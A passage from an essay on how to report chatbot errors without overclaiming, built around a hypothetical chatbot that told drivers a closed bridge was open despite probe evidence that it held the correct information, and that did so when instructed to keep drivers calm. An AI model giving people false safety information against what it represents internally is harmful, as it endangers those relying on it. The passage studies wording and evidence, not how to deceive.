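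> The chatbot told drivers that the bridge was open when it was closed. A test of the numbers inside the program suggests that it had the correct information. The test gets about 1 in 20 similar sentences wrong, and we don't yet know why the program gave the wrong answer.

A reader can infer from this that missing information may not have caused the mistake and that giving the chatbot a better map might not fix it. She has no reason to infer that the chatbot decided to deceive anyone. The rewrite keeps "told", which Bender and Inie would avoid, because readers can understand that drivers received a false message without a theory of machine speech. It also keeps "had the correct information" because people say the same of encyclopedias.

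If the evidence came from the model's answers instead, the rewrite should describe those:

> Without special instructions, the chatbot answered three times that the bridge was closed. When instructed to keep drivers calm, it answered that the bridge was open.

This version instead gives the city good reason to suspect that the instructions caused the answer, and the city can test what happens without them. Readers can also see why someone might call the answer a lie, and that the researchers observed no intention.

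Headlines have less room for explanation. "Chatbot lied about closed bridge" implies that the chatbot meant to deceive, while "Conversation simulator produces undesirable output" leaves out what a driver would want to know. "Chatbot told drivers closed bridge was open, despite signs it had correct information" is longer but claims only what the probe supports. If the researchers later changed the internal state and the chatbot's answer changed too, the reporter could add that the chatbot uses this information when it answers. The reporter would still need separate evidence to say that the chatbot would answer correctly if a worried driver asked again.
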